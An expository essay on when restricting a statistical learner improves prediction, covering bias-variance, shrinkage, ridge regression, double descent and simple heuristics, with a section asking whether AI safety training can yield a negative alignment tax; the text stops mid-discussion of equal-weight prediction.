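# When restricting a learner improves its performance, and whether AI safety training can do so

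## What it means to restrict a learner, and how that could help

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a rule for dealing with other cases. Learners range from very simple ones, such as fitting a straight line to a scatter of points, to very large ones, such as training a language model on trillions of words. A restriction is a limit on the rules the learner can return, on the information it can use, or on what the finished system may do. Restricted learners sometimes predict better than less restricted ones. AI safety training also restricts models. Developers usually expect it to make them somewhat less capable, but some researchers have argued that it could make them more capable.

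It is odd that a restriction should ever help. If an optimiser picks the best option from a set according to a known score, removing options can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse, because everything in the smaller set was already available in the larger one. People have reasoned similarly about evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended in 1947 that anyone estimating a probability should use all the available evidence, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to leave recorded observations unused. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) cites both as examples of the view that more information is always better, if the effort of finding it is ignored.

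The argument about optimisers is valid, but a learner does not have access to the score that matters, which is its score on new cases. It optimises its score on a sample instead.

### Fitting the sample and predicting new cases

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the standard theory with an imaginary underwater camera. A learner has to tell pictures of sea bass from other pictures, using only the size of the main object and the brightness of the image. Each picture is then a point in a square, and a candidate rule is a curve that divides the square in two. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can arrive at, such as all straight lines or all polynomial curves. A rule's error on the sample is the share of hand-labelled pictures it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a new picture from the same river wrong, which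 nobody can observe directly.

For a single rule chosen in advance, the law of large numbers brings the two rates together as the sample grows. But the learner chooses its rule after seeing the sample, and a rule can do well there by luck. A richer class contains more rules that might get lucky. Overfitting is the result: low error on the sample and much higher error on new cases. Learning theory controls it with a bound that covers the whole class at once. With high probability, every rule h in the class satisfies

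true risk of h ≤ sample error of h + ε

where ε shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the flexibility of the class. Flexibility has an exact meaning here, the VC dimension: the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points (provided they are not in a row) but never for four. A learner that picks the rule with the lowest sample error then ends up, with high probability, within 2ε of the best rule in its class.

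So the more-options argument holds for only one of the two terms in the guarantee. Enlarging the class can't make its best rule worse, but it also increases ε, so the total may be worse.

It is easy to show with real data that a more flexible learner can predict worse, which a looser guarantee alone does not prove. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The fit to the sample improved with every added degree. The error in predicting other days fell at first and then rose, and the polynomial of degree 4 predicted best.

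### Bias and variance

The arithmetic behind that U-shape comes from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Suppose a learner has to estimate some true value g(x) at an input x. Its answer f(x) depends on which sample it happened to receive. Write f̄(x) for the average of its answers over all possible samples of the same size, and E for an average over those samples. Then

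E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error from being systematically off target. The second is the variance, the error from reacting to chance features of one sample. The formula comes from writing f − g as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g), squaring it, and averaging. The cross term drops out because f − f̄ averages to zero. Predictions of individual observations also have error from the noise in those observations, which no learner can reduce.

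"Bias" here means systematic error, not prejudice. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, distinguish systematic error from unequal treatment of groups and from departures from an ideal way of reasoning, and a system can have one of these without the others. They also point out that bias improves accuracy only when it is of the right type, direction and size.

The decomposition explains how a learner that is wrong on average can still predict better than one that is unbiased. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed a temperature curve that was exactly a degree-3 polynomial and drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it. A degree-2 polynomial cannot reproduce that curve, whatever the data, while a degree-10 polynomial can and so has no bias. The degree-2 polynomial still predicted better, because the degree-10 polynomial changed so much from sample to sample. Geman and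 colleagues make the general point that, with a finite sample, a restricted estimator may outperform a flexible one even when the truth lies outside the restricted class.

A case with a single number shows how much hangs on the facts. Let m be an unknown quantity, and let X be one measurement of it that is right on average and has variance 1. Reporting X gives an expected squared error of 1, all of it variance. Now report X/2 instead. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variance falls to 0.25. The estimate now averages m/2, which is off by m/2, so the squared bias is 0.25m². The total is

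0.25 + 0.25m²

If m is 1, the error is 0.5, half that of the plain estimate. If m is 3, the error is 2.5, much worse than the plain estimate's. The two estimates have equal error when m² = 3, which means m is about 1.73 or −1.73.

Halving X is a bet that m is near zero. Someone who bet on 4 instead, and reported the point halfway between X and 4, would get the opposite results, with an error of 0.5 when m is 3 and 2.5 when m is 1. Halving also becomes less useful with more data. The average of four measurements has a variance of 0.25, but halving that average gives an error of 0.3125 when m is 1. A restriction that cut the error in half with one measurement therefore increases it by a quarter with four. For this reason, practical methods such as ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, adjust how strongly they restrict the estimate.

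### Some bias is necessary, but which?

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out, in a particular sense, a learner that makes no such bets and simply follows the data.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a learner that predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. Each day's oatmeal is either tasty or not, so there are eight possible histories. Every learner, even one that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen, gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every learner therefore has an expected error of one half. The general theorem extends this result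 to classification. Averaged evenly over all possible ways of labelling the cases it has not seen, every learner does as well as guessing.

The weak point is the even average, because weighting all labellings equally assumes that past cases carry no information about future ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. Under equal weighting, it is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early criticism that the assumption describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". They see no reason to accept this assumption, but they keep a weaker claim that does not need it. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Every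 such learner therefore has an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it favour one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well.

Even this weaker claim means that there is no unrestricted learner to use as a neutral baseline, so comparing a "free" learner with a restricted one always means comparing two sets of biases.

Learning theory gives a reason to use a small class of functions, but no help in choosing which one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We observe that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each possible output. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, because the function seems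 to return its input. One way to justify the guess is that straight lines form a small class, with only 361 members (the arithmetic wraps around at 19), so a line that fits is unlikely to fit by luck. But the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² also form a class of exactly 361 functions, and one of them passes through all three points and sends 0 to 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success with lines does not justify preferring them, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) are less troubled by this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measured how far real datasets can be compressed and found far more structure than random labelling would produce. They also reshaped tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer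 vision, which still generalised. This evidence suggests that a general preference for simple rules suits a great many real problems. However, it is evidence about the world we happen to live in, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats such a preference as a substantive assumption that still needs a justification.

A safety constraint can improve a model's performance on a task only if it favours the right answers on that task, and whether it does has to be tested empirically. The theorems do not make it any more likely that a given constraint will help.

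### Hard and soft restrictions

A restriction can be hard or soft. A hard restriction removes hypotheses or actions, as when a learner may return only straight lines. A soft restriction makes some of them less likely without excluding any. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-degree polynomial trained with a larger penalty on higher-degree terms, which is a form of regularisation. If the data lie on a line, a line fits them with the least penalty. If the data curve, the polynomial can still use higher-degree terms, but the penalty is larger. In the paper's tests on three problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 at every sample size.

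Halving a measurement X is also a soft restriction, because any estimate is still possible if X is extreme enough. X/2 is the best estimate for someone whose prior (the weight given to each value before seeing data) is a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1.

Wilson objects to the phrase "bias-variance trade-off" because, in his view, a flexible learner with a well-chosen preference can have both low bias and low variance. He also argues that large neural networks need no hard restrictions.

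### Hypotheses, information and behaviour

For AI safety, what a restriction applies to matters more than how strict it is. The examples so far have mostly limited hypotheses. Limiting information works in a similar way, because ignoring a clue is equivalent to considering only rules that do not depend on it. A forecaster who uses only one of eight clues has fewer quantities to estimate from the sample, so the forecasts have less variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "less-is-more effect" for cases in which less information or computation gives more accurate predictions, even when using more would take no time or effort.

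A restriction on behaviour limits what a system does with whatever it has learned. A diagnostic program might have to pass doubtful scans to a doctor, and a language model might have to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. Most safety constraints are of this sort, and the argument from variance does not automatically apply to them. If a filter blocks certain answers from an otherwise unchanged model, the model's estimates are as noisy as before. The filter would not affect the model's score on an algebra test, but it could lower the score on a chemistry test by blocking some correct answers.

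Limiting a system's behaviour can help when the limit removes options that look better than they are. This again depends on a gap between the score the system optimises and the one that counts. For example, a system might choose between option A, known to be worth 1, and option B, which is worth 0 but looks like 2 half the time and like −2 the other half. If it takes whatever looks best, it will choose B half the time and earn 0.5 on average. If B is forbidden, it earns 1. But if B is really worth 2, and looks like 4 or 0 equally often, the unrestricted system averages 1.5, and forbidding B lowers that to 1.

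Developers mostly put safety constraints into language models by training, which changes the same parameters the model uses to do algebra. This is another way in which the filter is too simple a picture.

### Safety training and the alignment tax

A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is any further training, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which ones they prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. Developers use both methods to make models helpful as well as safe. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far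 the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this penalty as a soft constraint.

The same paper defines the alignment tax, a term whose scope people dispute, as a difference between two scores on tests of general ability:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after it

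If a model's score falls from 60 to 57, the alignment tax is 3. If it rises from 60 to 62, the tax is −2, and any tax below zero is called a negative alignment tax. The term "safety tax" in some papers means the same thing as alignment tax.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference. Training moves the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the safety examples. For a small step, the change in the error on some other task, such as coding, is approximately

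−η ⟨g_safe, g_task⟩

where η is the size of the step, g_safe and g_task are the gradients (the directions in which each error rises fastest), and the brackets denote their inner product, which is positive when the two point broadly the same way. If they conflict, a step toward safety makes the coding worse. The proposed remedy is to strip from every safety step the part that lies along the directions important for general ability. The authors do not claim that interference accounts for the whole tax. Badly chosen data and poorly calibrated refusals can contribute too.

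They are concerned with conflict between the two gradients, but the expression can be positive or negative. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the safety step also reduces error on the other task, and removing the shared part would lose that benefit. A negative alignment tax is therefore mathematically unremarkable, at least for small steps and for error on the training objective. This does not show whether it happens in real models on tests people care about.

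The measured effect of safety training depends on which model counts as "before". Sun and colleagues' formula starts from the pre-trained model. That model has not been trained to follow instructions and may do badly on a test for that reason alone, so a higher score afterwards could come from the helpfulness training that developers often give alongside safety training. Attributing the gain to safety training requires a comparison with a model that has had all the same training except the safety part. The closest model in practice is a helpful-only model, which developers train to assist users without the additional training to refuse or avoid harm.

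## Shrinking estimates toward a fixed value

Halving a single measurement improves the estimate only if the true value is near zero, and one measurement gives little evidence of whether it is. When there are several quantities to estimate, the measurements together give some evidence about how much to shrink them. In the mid-1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that with three or more quantities, one can always do better in total than by reporting each measurement unchanged. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a simple formula that does so.

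### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose there are N unknown quantities μ₁, …, μ_N and one measurement of each, z₁, …, z_N. The measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with variance 1. Reporting the measurements gives an expected squared error of 1 for each quantity, or N in total. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

estimate of μᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)/S) zᵢ, where S = z₁² + … + z_N²

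Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows where the factor comes from. If the true values were drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with variance A, the best estimate of each would be its measurement multiplied by 1 − 1/(A + 1). If A were 1, for example, each measurement would be halved. A is unknown, but the measurements would have variance A + 1, and (N − 2)/S would equal 1/(A + 1) on average, so the formula uses (N − 2)/S in place of 1/(A + 1). If the measurements are mostly large, the formula shrinks them very little.

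This derivation assumes that the true values cluster around zero, but James and Stein's theorem does not. When N is at least three, their estimator's total expected squared error is below N whatever the true values are.

The proof is short. For any estimator μ̂ that varies smoothly with the data, the total expected error equals

E Σ(zᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² − N + 2 E Σ ∂μ̂ᵢ/∂zᵢ

The first sum is the distance the estimates have moved from the measurements, and the last is how strongly they respond to them. Reporting the measurements unchanged gives 0 − N + 2N = N. For the James–Stein formula, the first sum is (N − 2)²/S and the last is N − (N − 2)²/S, so the total comes to

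N − (N − 2)² E[1/S]

S is always positive, so this is always less than N. With two quantities, N − 2 is zero, so the formula does not change the measurements.

With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, E[1/S] is 1/8, and the total error is 10 − 64/8 = 2, against 10 for the separate measurements. As the true values move away from zero, S grows and the gain gets smaller, but never becomes a loss. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper limit on the error that depends only on how far the true values are from the shrinkage point. The table uses this limit to compare the formula with halving every measurement.

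| True value of all ten quantities | Measurements as they stand | Every measurement halved | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | at most 6.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | at most 9.4 |

James–Stein makes the same kind of bet as halving but withdraws most of the stake when the data look unfavorable.

The shrinkage point can be any guess made before seeing the data, or it can be the average of the measurements, in which case the theorem requires at least four quantities. The theorem holds even if the quantities are unrelated. But the gain is large only if the true values are close to the shrinkage point relative to the noise, and there is usually no reason to expect that for unrelated quantities.

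### Baseball, and who bears the error

Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 major league baseball players. They took each player's batting average (the share of official turns at bat that end in a hit) over his first 45 turns of the 1970 season, and predicted his average for the rest of it. They rescaled the averages to give each a variance of about 1, then moved each one toward the group average, keeping 21% of its original distance. These predictions had a total squared error of 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the players' own early averages, and were closer than the early averages for 15 of the 18 players.

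One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included because he was an unusually good hitter. He averaged .400 in his first 45 turns. The formula predicted that he would average .290 afterwards, but he averaged .346.

The theorem concerns total error, and shrinkage can make the estimate of a single quantity much worse. Efron's chapter reports a simulation with ten quantities, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Across a thousand runs, shrinking reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine, but it nearly doubled the error on the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage can multiply the expected error on one of k quantities by about k/4 in the worst case. Efron thinks this risk explains why statisticians still use unshrunken estimates so widely.

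A partial remedy is to limit how far shrinkage may move any one estimate. With one such limit, Efron and Morris cut the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the overall savings. The prediction for Clemente became .351, very close to the truth. But the largest error in the data increased, because the limit kept Thurman Munson's prediction closer to his bad start. He had started the season at .178 and then hit .316.

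It makes sense to shrink noisier measurements more. Efron and Morris did this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its age distribution predicted, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinking reduced its estimate to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%.

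### Ridge regression

Regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of several predictors. Ordinary least squares picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the squared error on the sample. If two predictors are nearly identical, such as two measurements of the same person's height, the data determine the sum of their coefficients fairly well but hardly constrain the difference. Least squares may then give estimates such as 50 and −49 when the true values are 0.5 and 0.5.

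Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed a remedy. Ridge regression minimises

squared error on the sample + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

where the penalty λ is a number the analyst chooses. In matrix form, with the predictors in a table X, least squares gives (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy and ridge gives (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the data, the independent directions in which the predictors vary together. If d² is the total squared spread of the sample in one of these directions, ridge multiplies the least squares estimate along it by d²/(d² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with d² = 9 keeps 90% of its estimate and a direction with d² = 0.25 keeps 20%. Least squares is noisiest in the directions where the data vary least, so ridge shrinks most where the estimates are least reliable.

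Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always gives a lower total expected error in the coefficients than least squares does. This is compatible with the Gauss–Markov theorem, which shows that least squares is the best linear unbiased method under standard assumptions. Ridge estimates are biased, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, so the theorem does not cover them.

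The reason a small penalty always helps is visible in a single direction. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and α the true coefficient along that direction. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

(σ²d² + λ²α²)/(d² + λ)²

The bias term contains λ², so it barely grows when λ first rises above zero, while the variance starts to fall immediately. The error in each direction keeps falling until λ reaches that direction's value of σ²/α². A penalty below the smallest of these values therefore improves the estimate in every direction.

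In practice, σ² and α are unknown. Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* notes that there are many methods for estimating the best penalty and no consensus on which to use. The usual approach is to try a range of penalties and keep the one that predicts held-out data best. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) avoid most of this search by estimating the signal and the noise from one or two preliminary regressions and computing the penalty from those estimates. On their synthetic data, the resulting predictions were close to the best possible.

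Ridge also has a Bayesian reading, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, sets out. Suppose that before seeing the data we expect each coefficient to come from a bell curve (a Gaussian prior) centered on zero. The best estimate after seeing the data is then exactly the ridge estimate, with

λ = variance of the noise ÷ variance of the prior

A strong belief that the coefficients are small corresponds to a narrow prior, which gives a large penalty λ. If the noise variance is 1, a prior variance of 1 gives λ = 1 and a prior variance of 0.01 gives λ = 100. Some simple rules of thumb are the limit of regression as the prior grows stronger.

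A hard restriction gives the same estimate as the penalty if we minimise the sample error while keeping the sum of squared coefficients below a cap c chosen to match λ. In this case, the hard and soft restrictions differ only in how they are described.

### A false restriction in portfolio choice

A ridge prior can be roughly right, but some restrictions improve the result even though they are known to be wrong. A well-known example comes from finance.

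To divide money among stocks so that the return varies as little as possible, an investor has to estimate the variance of each stock and the covariance of each pair from past returns. For 500 stocks, that makes 125,250 numbers. The calculated portfolio often gives some stocks negative weights, which means selling them short, or borrowing them and selling them. Portfolios built with short sales forbidden often turned out less risky than those built without the ban, even though the ban usually excludes the portfolio with the lowest true risk. That portfolio usually contains short positions because stocks tend to rise and fall with the market.

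Jagannathan and Ma explained why in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (2003). They proved that the ban has exactly the same effect as altering the estimated covariances and then optimising without the ban. The alteration lowers the covariances of the stocks the investor would otherwise have sold short. These stocks mostly have high estimated covariances, and the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high by chance, so the ban acts like shrinkage.

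Suppose stock A has variance 1, stock B has variance 4, and an investor who wants the lowest-variance portfolio estimates their covariance at 1.5. The calculation puts 125% of the money in A and −25% in B. If short sales are forbidden, everything goes into A, which is also what the unrestricted calculation would give if the covariance were 1 and the variance of B were 3. Now suppose the true covariance is 1.2. The best portfolio still has a short position of about 8% in B, so the ban rules it out. But the unrestricted investor ends up with a variance of 1.06, and the restricted one with a variance of 1. If the estimate of 1.5 had been correct, the unrestricted portfolio would have had a variance of 0.875, and the ban would have done harm.

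In Jagannathan and Ma's tests on stock returns, portfolios built from raw covariance estimates under a ban on short selling did as well as portfolios built from much more refined estimates, including ones that explicitly shrink the covariances.

### More parameters than data

Hoerl and Kennard's proof assumes that there are at least as many observations as coefficients. Modern models often have far more coefficients than observations, and infinitely many settings then fit the sample perfectly, including its noise. In linear regression, software usually returns the setting with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, also reaches this solution if it starts with all coefficients at zero. Ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks toward zero.

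Picking the smallest solution is already a restriction, although nobody has added a penalty. Statisticians call this implicit regularisation.

It explains a pattern called double descent, which at first seems to contradict the idea that error falls and then rises as a model gets more flexible. To demonstrate the pattern, Hastie simulated 100 noisy observations of nine inputs and fitted curves with more and more parameters to them. The error on new cases rose enormously as the number of parameters approached 100, then fell again as the number increased to 271. At 100 parameters, essentially one curve passes through every noisy point, and it has to swing wildly between them. With more parameters, many curves pass through every point, and the one with the smallest coefficients is smoother.

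Extra parameters can make a solution smaller. If a model must fit a single observation whose output is 1, using one predictor with value 1, the coefficient must be 1. With four such predictors, each coefficient can be 1/4, and the sum of their squares drops from 1 to 1/4. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that this shrinkage is why the variance falls again once there are more parameters than observations.

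The second descent does not always reach a lower error than the first. Hastie and colleagues find that when the predictors are unrelated to each other and the model includes everything that matters, the error is lowest with fewer parameters than observations. But if the predictors are all noisy readings of a few underlying factors, each new one adds information about those factors, and the error can keep falling as more are added.

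A well-chosen penalty removes the peak. In Hastie's simulation, the error of tuned ridge regression was nearly flat across all model sizes and lowest at about 20 parameters. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that for certain linear models with the best penalty, neither a larger model nor a larger sample ever makes predictions worse. Without a penalty, either can make them worse, since even adding data may bring the number of observations closer to the number of parameters. Tuning the penalty also reduced double descent in their experiments with neural networks. The peak therefore results from restricting the learner too little at one particular ratio of parameters to data. It also shows that a parameter count is a poor measure of how restricted a learner is.

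### When the best penalty is zero or negative

If implicit regularisation is already strong, an explicit penalty may not improve predictions further. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found this when they used gene activity in the livers of 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, predictions were best with a clearly positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five measurements and close to the best for another four.

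Their explanation is that a few directions in which gene activity varies a lot carry most of the useful information, while thousands of weak directions act as a penalty. They prove a precise version of this. If you append q columns of pure noise, each with variance λ/q, to any dataset and compute the minimum-norm solution, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ as q grows. The fit depends on the table of inner products between pairs of observations. The noise columns add about λ to the inner product of each observation with itself, as ridge does, and almost nothing to the others, because random entries cancel out.

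A large enough pool of weak predictors can shrink the coefficients too much, in which case the best explicit penalty is negative. A negative λ makes the factor d²/(d² + λ) greater than 1, so it enlarges the coefficients. The method breaks down when −λ reaches the smallest d² in the sample. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty as the total penalty needed minus the penalty the weak predictors already supply. If the total needed is 30 and the weak predictors supply 80, the best explicit penalty is −50.

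Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 observations with predictors that were all weakly correlated and equally informative. The best penalty was positive when there were few predictors, turned negative at about 600, and was −150 at 1,000. When they predicted the value of handwritten digits from 64 training images and 2,000 features, the best penalty was about −80. That figure excludes 20 of their 100 training sets, in which some negative penalties made the error extremely large. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) reports that zero or negative penalties can also help in certain two-layer neural networks.

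Earlier theory found that the best penalty is always positive, even with more parameters than data, but it assumed that the true coefficients point in a random direction. Hastie and colleagues confirm that under this assumption tuned ridge always beats the minimum-norm solution. But Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021) show in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* that when the outcome depends mainly on the directions in which the predictors vary most, and the noise is not too strong, fitting noisy data perfectly with no penalty can be better than any positive penalty.

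*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) arrives at negative adjustments to the ridge penalty in the opposite situation, where datasets are small and the useful information lies in the weak directions, which ridge shrinks most. If the existing penalty is too strong, it suppresses information the model needs, and the best adjustment is negative. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, negative adjustments helped only under the conditions their theory predicts. This is compatible with Hoerl and Kennard's theorem because the theorem starts from no penalty, whereas Kim and Oh start from one that is already too strong.

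All these results assume that new cases resemble the training data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) drops that assumption. It shows that the best penalty is always positive when new cases resemble the training data and there are fewer parameters than observations. If the relation between predictors and outcome changes after training, however, the best penalty can be negative even with plenty of data for every parameter.

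For example, suppose a coefficient's true value is 1 during training and 2 afterwards, and its estimate is right on average for the training period, with variance 0.25. The multiplier that minimizes the expected squared error during training is 0.8, which reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.2. After the change, the same estimate multiplied by 0.8 has an expected squared error of 1.6, compared with 1.25 if it is left alone and 0.8 if it is multiplied by 1.6.

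## Simple decision rules against regression

A ridge penalty pulls the coefficients of a regression toward zero but still estimates their sizes from the data. Psychologists who study judgment have tested much more restrictive rules, which give every piece of evidence the same weight or base each decision on a single piece. They call such a rule a heuristic, a procedure that leaves out part of the available information. With small samples, some heuristics have predicted better than regression, but researchers disagree about whether leaving out information is the reason.

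### Tallying and take-the-best

The two best-known heuristics are used to answer questions about pairs, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. They rely on cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city. A cue discriminates between two cities if the answer is yes for one and no for the other.

Tallying counts the cues that favor each city and chooses the city with more. If the counts are equal, the choice is random.

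Take-the-best decides on a single cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced it as a model of how people draw conclusions from memory. It has three parts:

1. Search rule: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that discriminates.
3. Decision rule: choose the city that this cue points to.

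The 1996 version has a preliminary step for people who recognise only one of the two cities, which is to choose that one.

A cue's validity is the share of correct answers among the pairs in which it discriminates. If a cue discriminates in four of five comparisons and points to the larger city in three of those four, its validity is 0.75. The calculation treats each cue separately, so a cue's validity is not reduced when another cue carries nearly the same information.

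Gigerenzer and Goldstein's paper includes a table of real cue values for German cities. The table below uses five of those cues, which we assume are listed from most to least valid.

| Cue | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | no | no | no |
| Exposition site | yes | no | yes |
| Major-league soccer team | no | yes | no |
| Intercity train line | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | no | yes | no |
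| Population | 626,973 | 551,219 | 511,079 |

To decide whether Essen or Bremen is larger, take-the-best first checks whether either is the national capital. Neither is, so it moves on to whether either is an exposition site. Only Essen is, so it picks Essen and stops. Tallying gives Essen one point and Bremen two, so it picks Bremen. Essen is larger, so take-the-best is right.

But Leipzig has the same five answers as Essen. Take-the-best therefore wrongly picks Leipzig over Bremen, while tallying correctly picks Bremen. No fixed rule that uses only these five cues can get both pairs right, so a fair comparison of the two heuristics needs many pairs.

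### Twenty data sets

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and other psychologists found that equal weights, or tallying, predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes this was "impossible". But the early tests were flawed, because the researchers fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, and did not do the same for tallying.

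Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with a contest on 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. The tasks included judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses sold for more. Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the same data in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They report that the sets contain 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues, with numerical cues split at the median into yes or no.

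The contest used cross-validation. Each method learned from one part of a data set and then answered questions about the rest, over many random splits. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages in a table that includes a fourth method, Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
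|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine points on new data, while the three heuristics lost four each. Gigerenzer and Brighton had asked experienced decision theorists what they expected, and the theorists typically predicted that take-the-best would score five to ten points below regression.

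The differences are small, though, and tallying leads regression by only one point. The random splits don't explain that lead, since the 95% confidence interval for each method on each data set was at most 0.4 points. A different collection of 20 data sets might still give a different average.

Deciding on one cue is no advantage in itself. Minimalist also does this and looks up the fewest cues, but it predicts worst, three points behind regression. Take-the-best does six points better than Minimalist because it has learned from the data which cues to look up first.

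Regression may have been easy to beat. In 2003 Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the city task with a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind with larger samples. But the test included the cities used for training, which helps methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with proper cross-validation, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), Brighton and Gigerenzer show similar results for house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals, with take-the-best ahead at most sample sizes.

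### When equal weights predict better

Tallying tends to succeed when a linear formula explains no more than about half of the variation in the outcome, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues are correlated. Einhorn and Hogarth worked out these conditions in 1975, and Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise them. The house-price data in the contest had 22 houses and 10 cues, or about two cases per cue.

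A small example shows why all three conditions matter. Suppose an outcome equals 0.6 times one cue plus 0.4 times another, plus noise with variance 1. The cues are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. With n cases, regression estimates each weight with a variance of about 1/n, which adds 2/n to its squared prediction error. A formula with equal weights estimates only one number, so estimation adds only 1/n. But each weight is off by 0.1, which adds another 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

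| Cases | Error added by estimating both weights | Error added by equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With noise of variance σ² and a correlation of r between the cues, equal weights predict better as long as

n < 50σ²/(1 − r)

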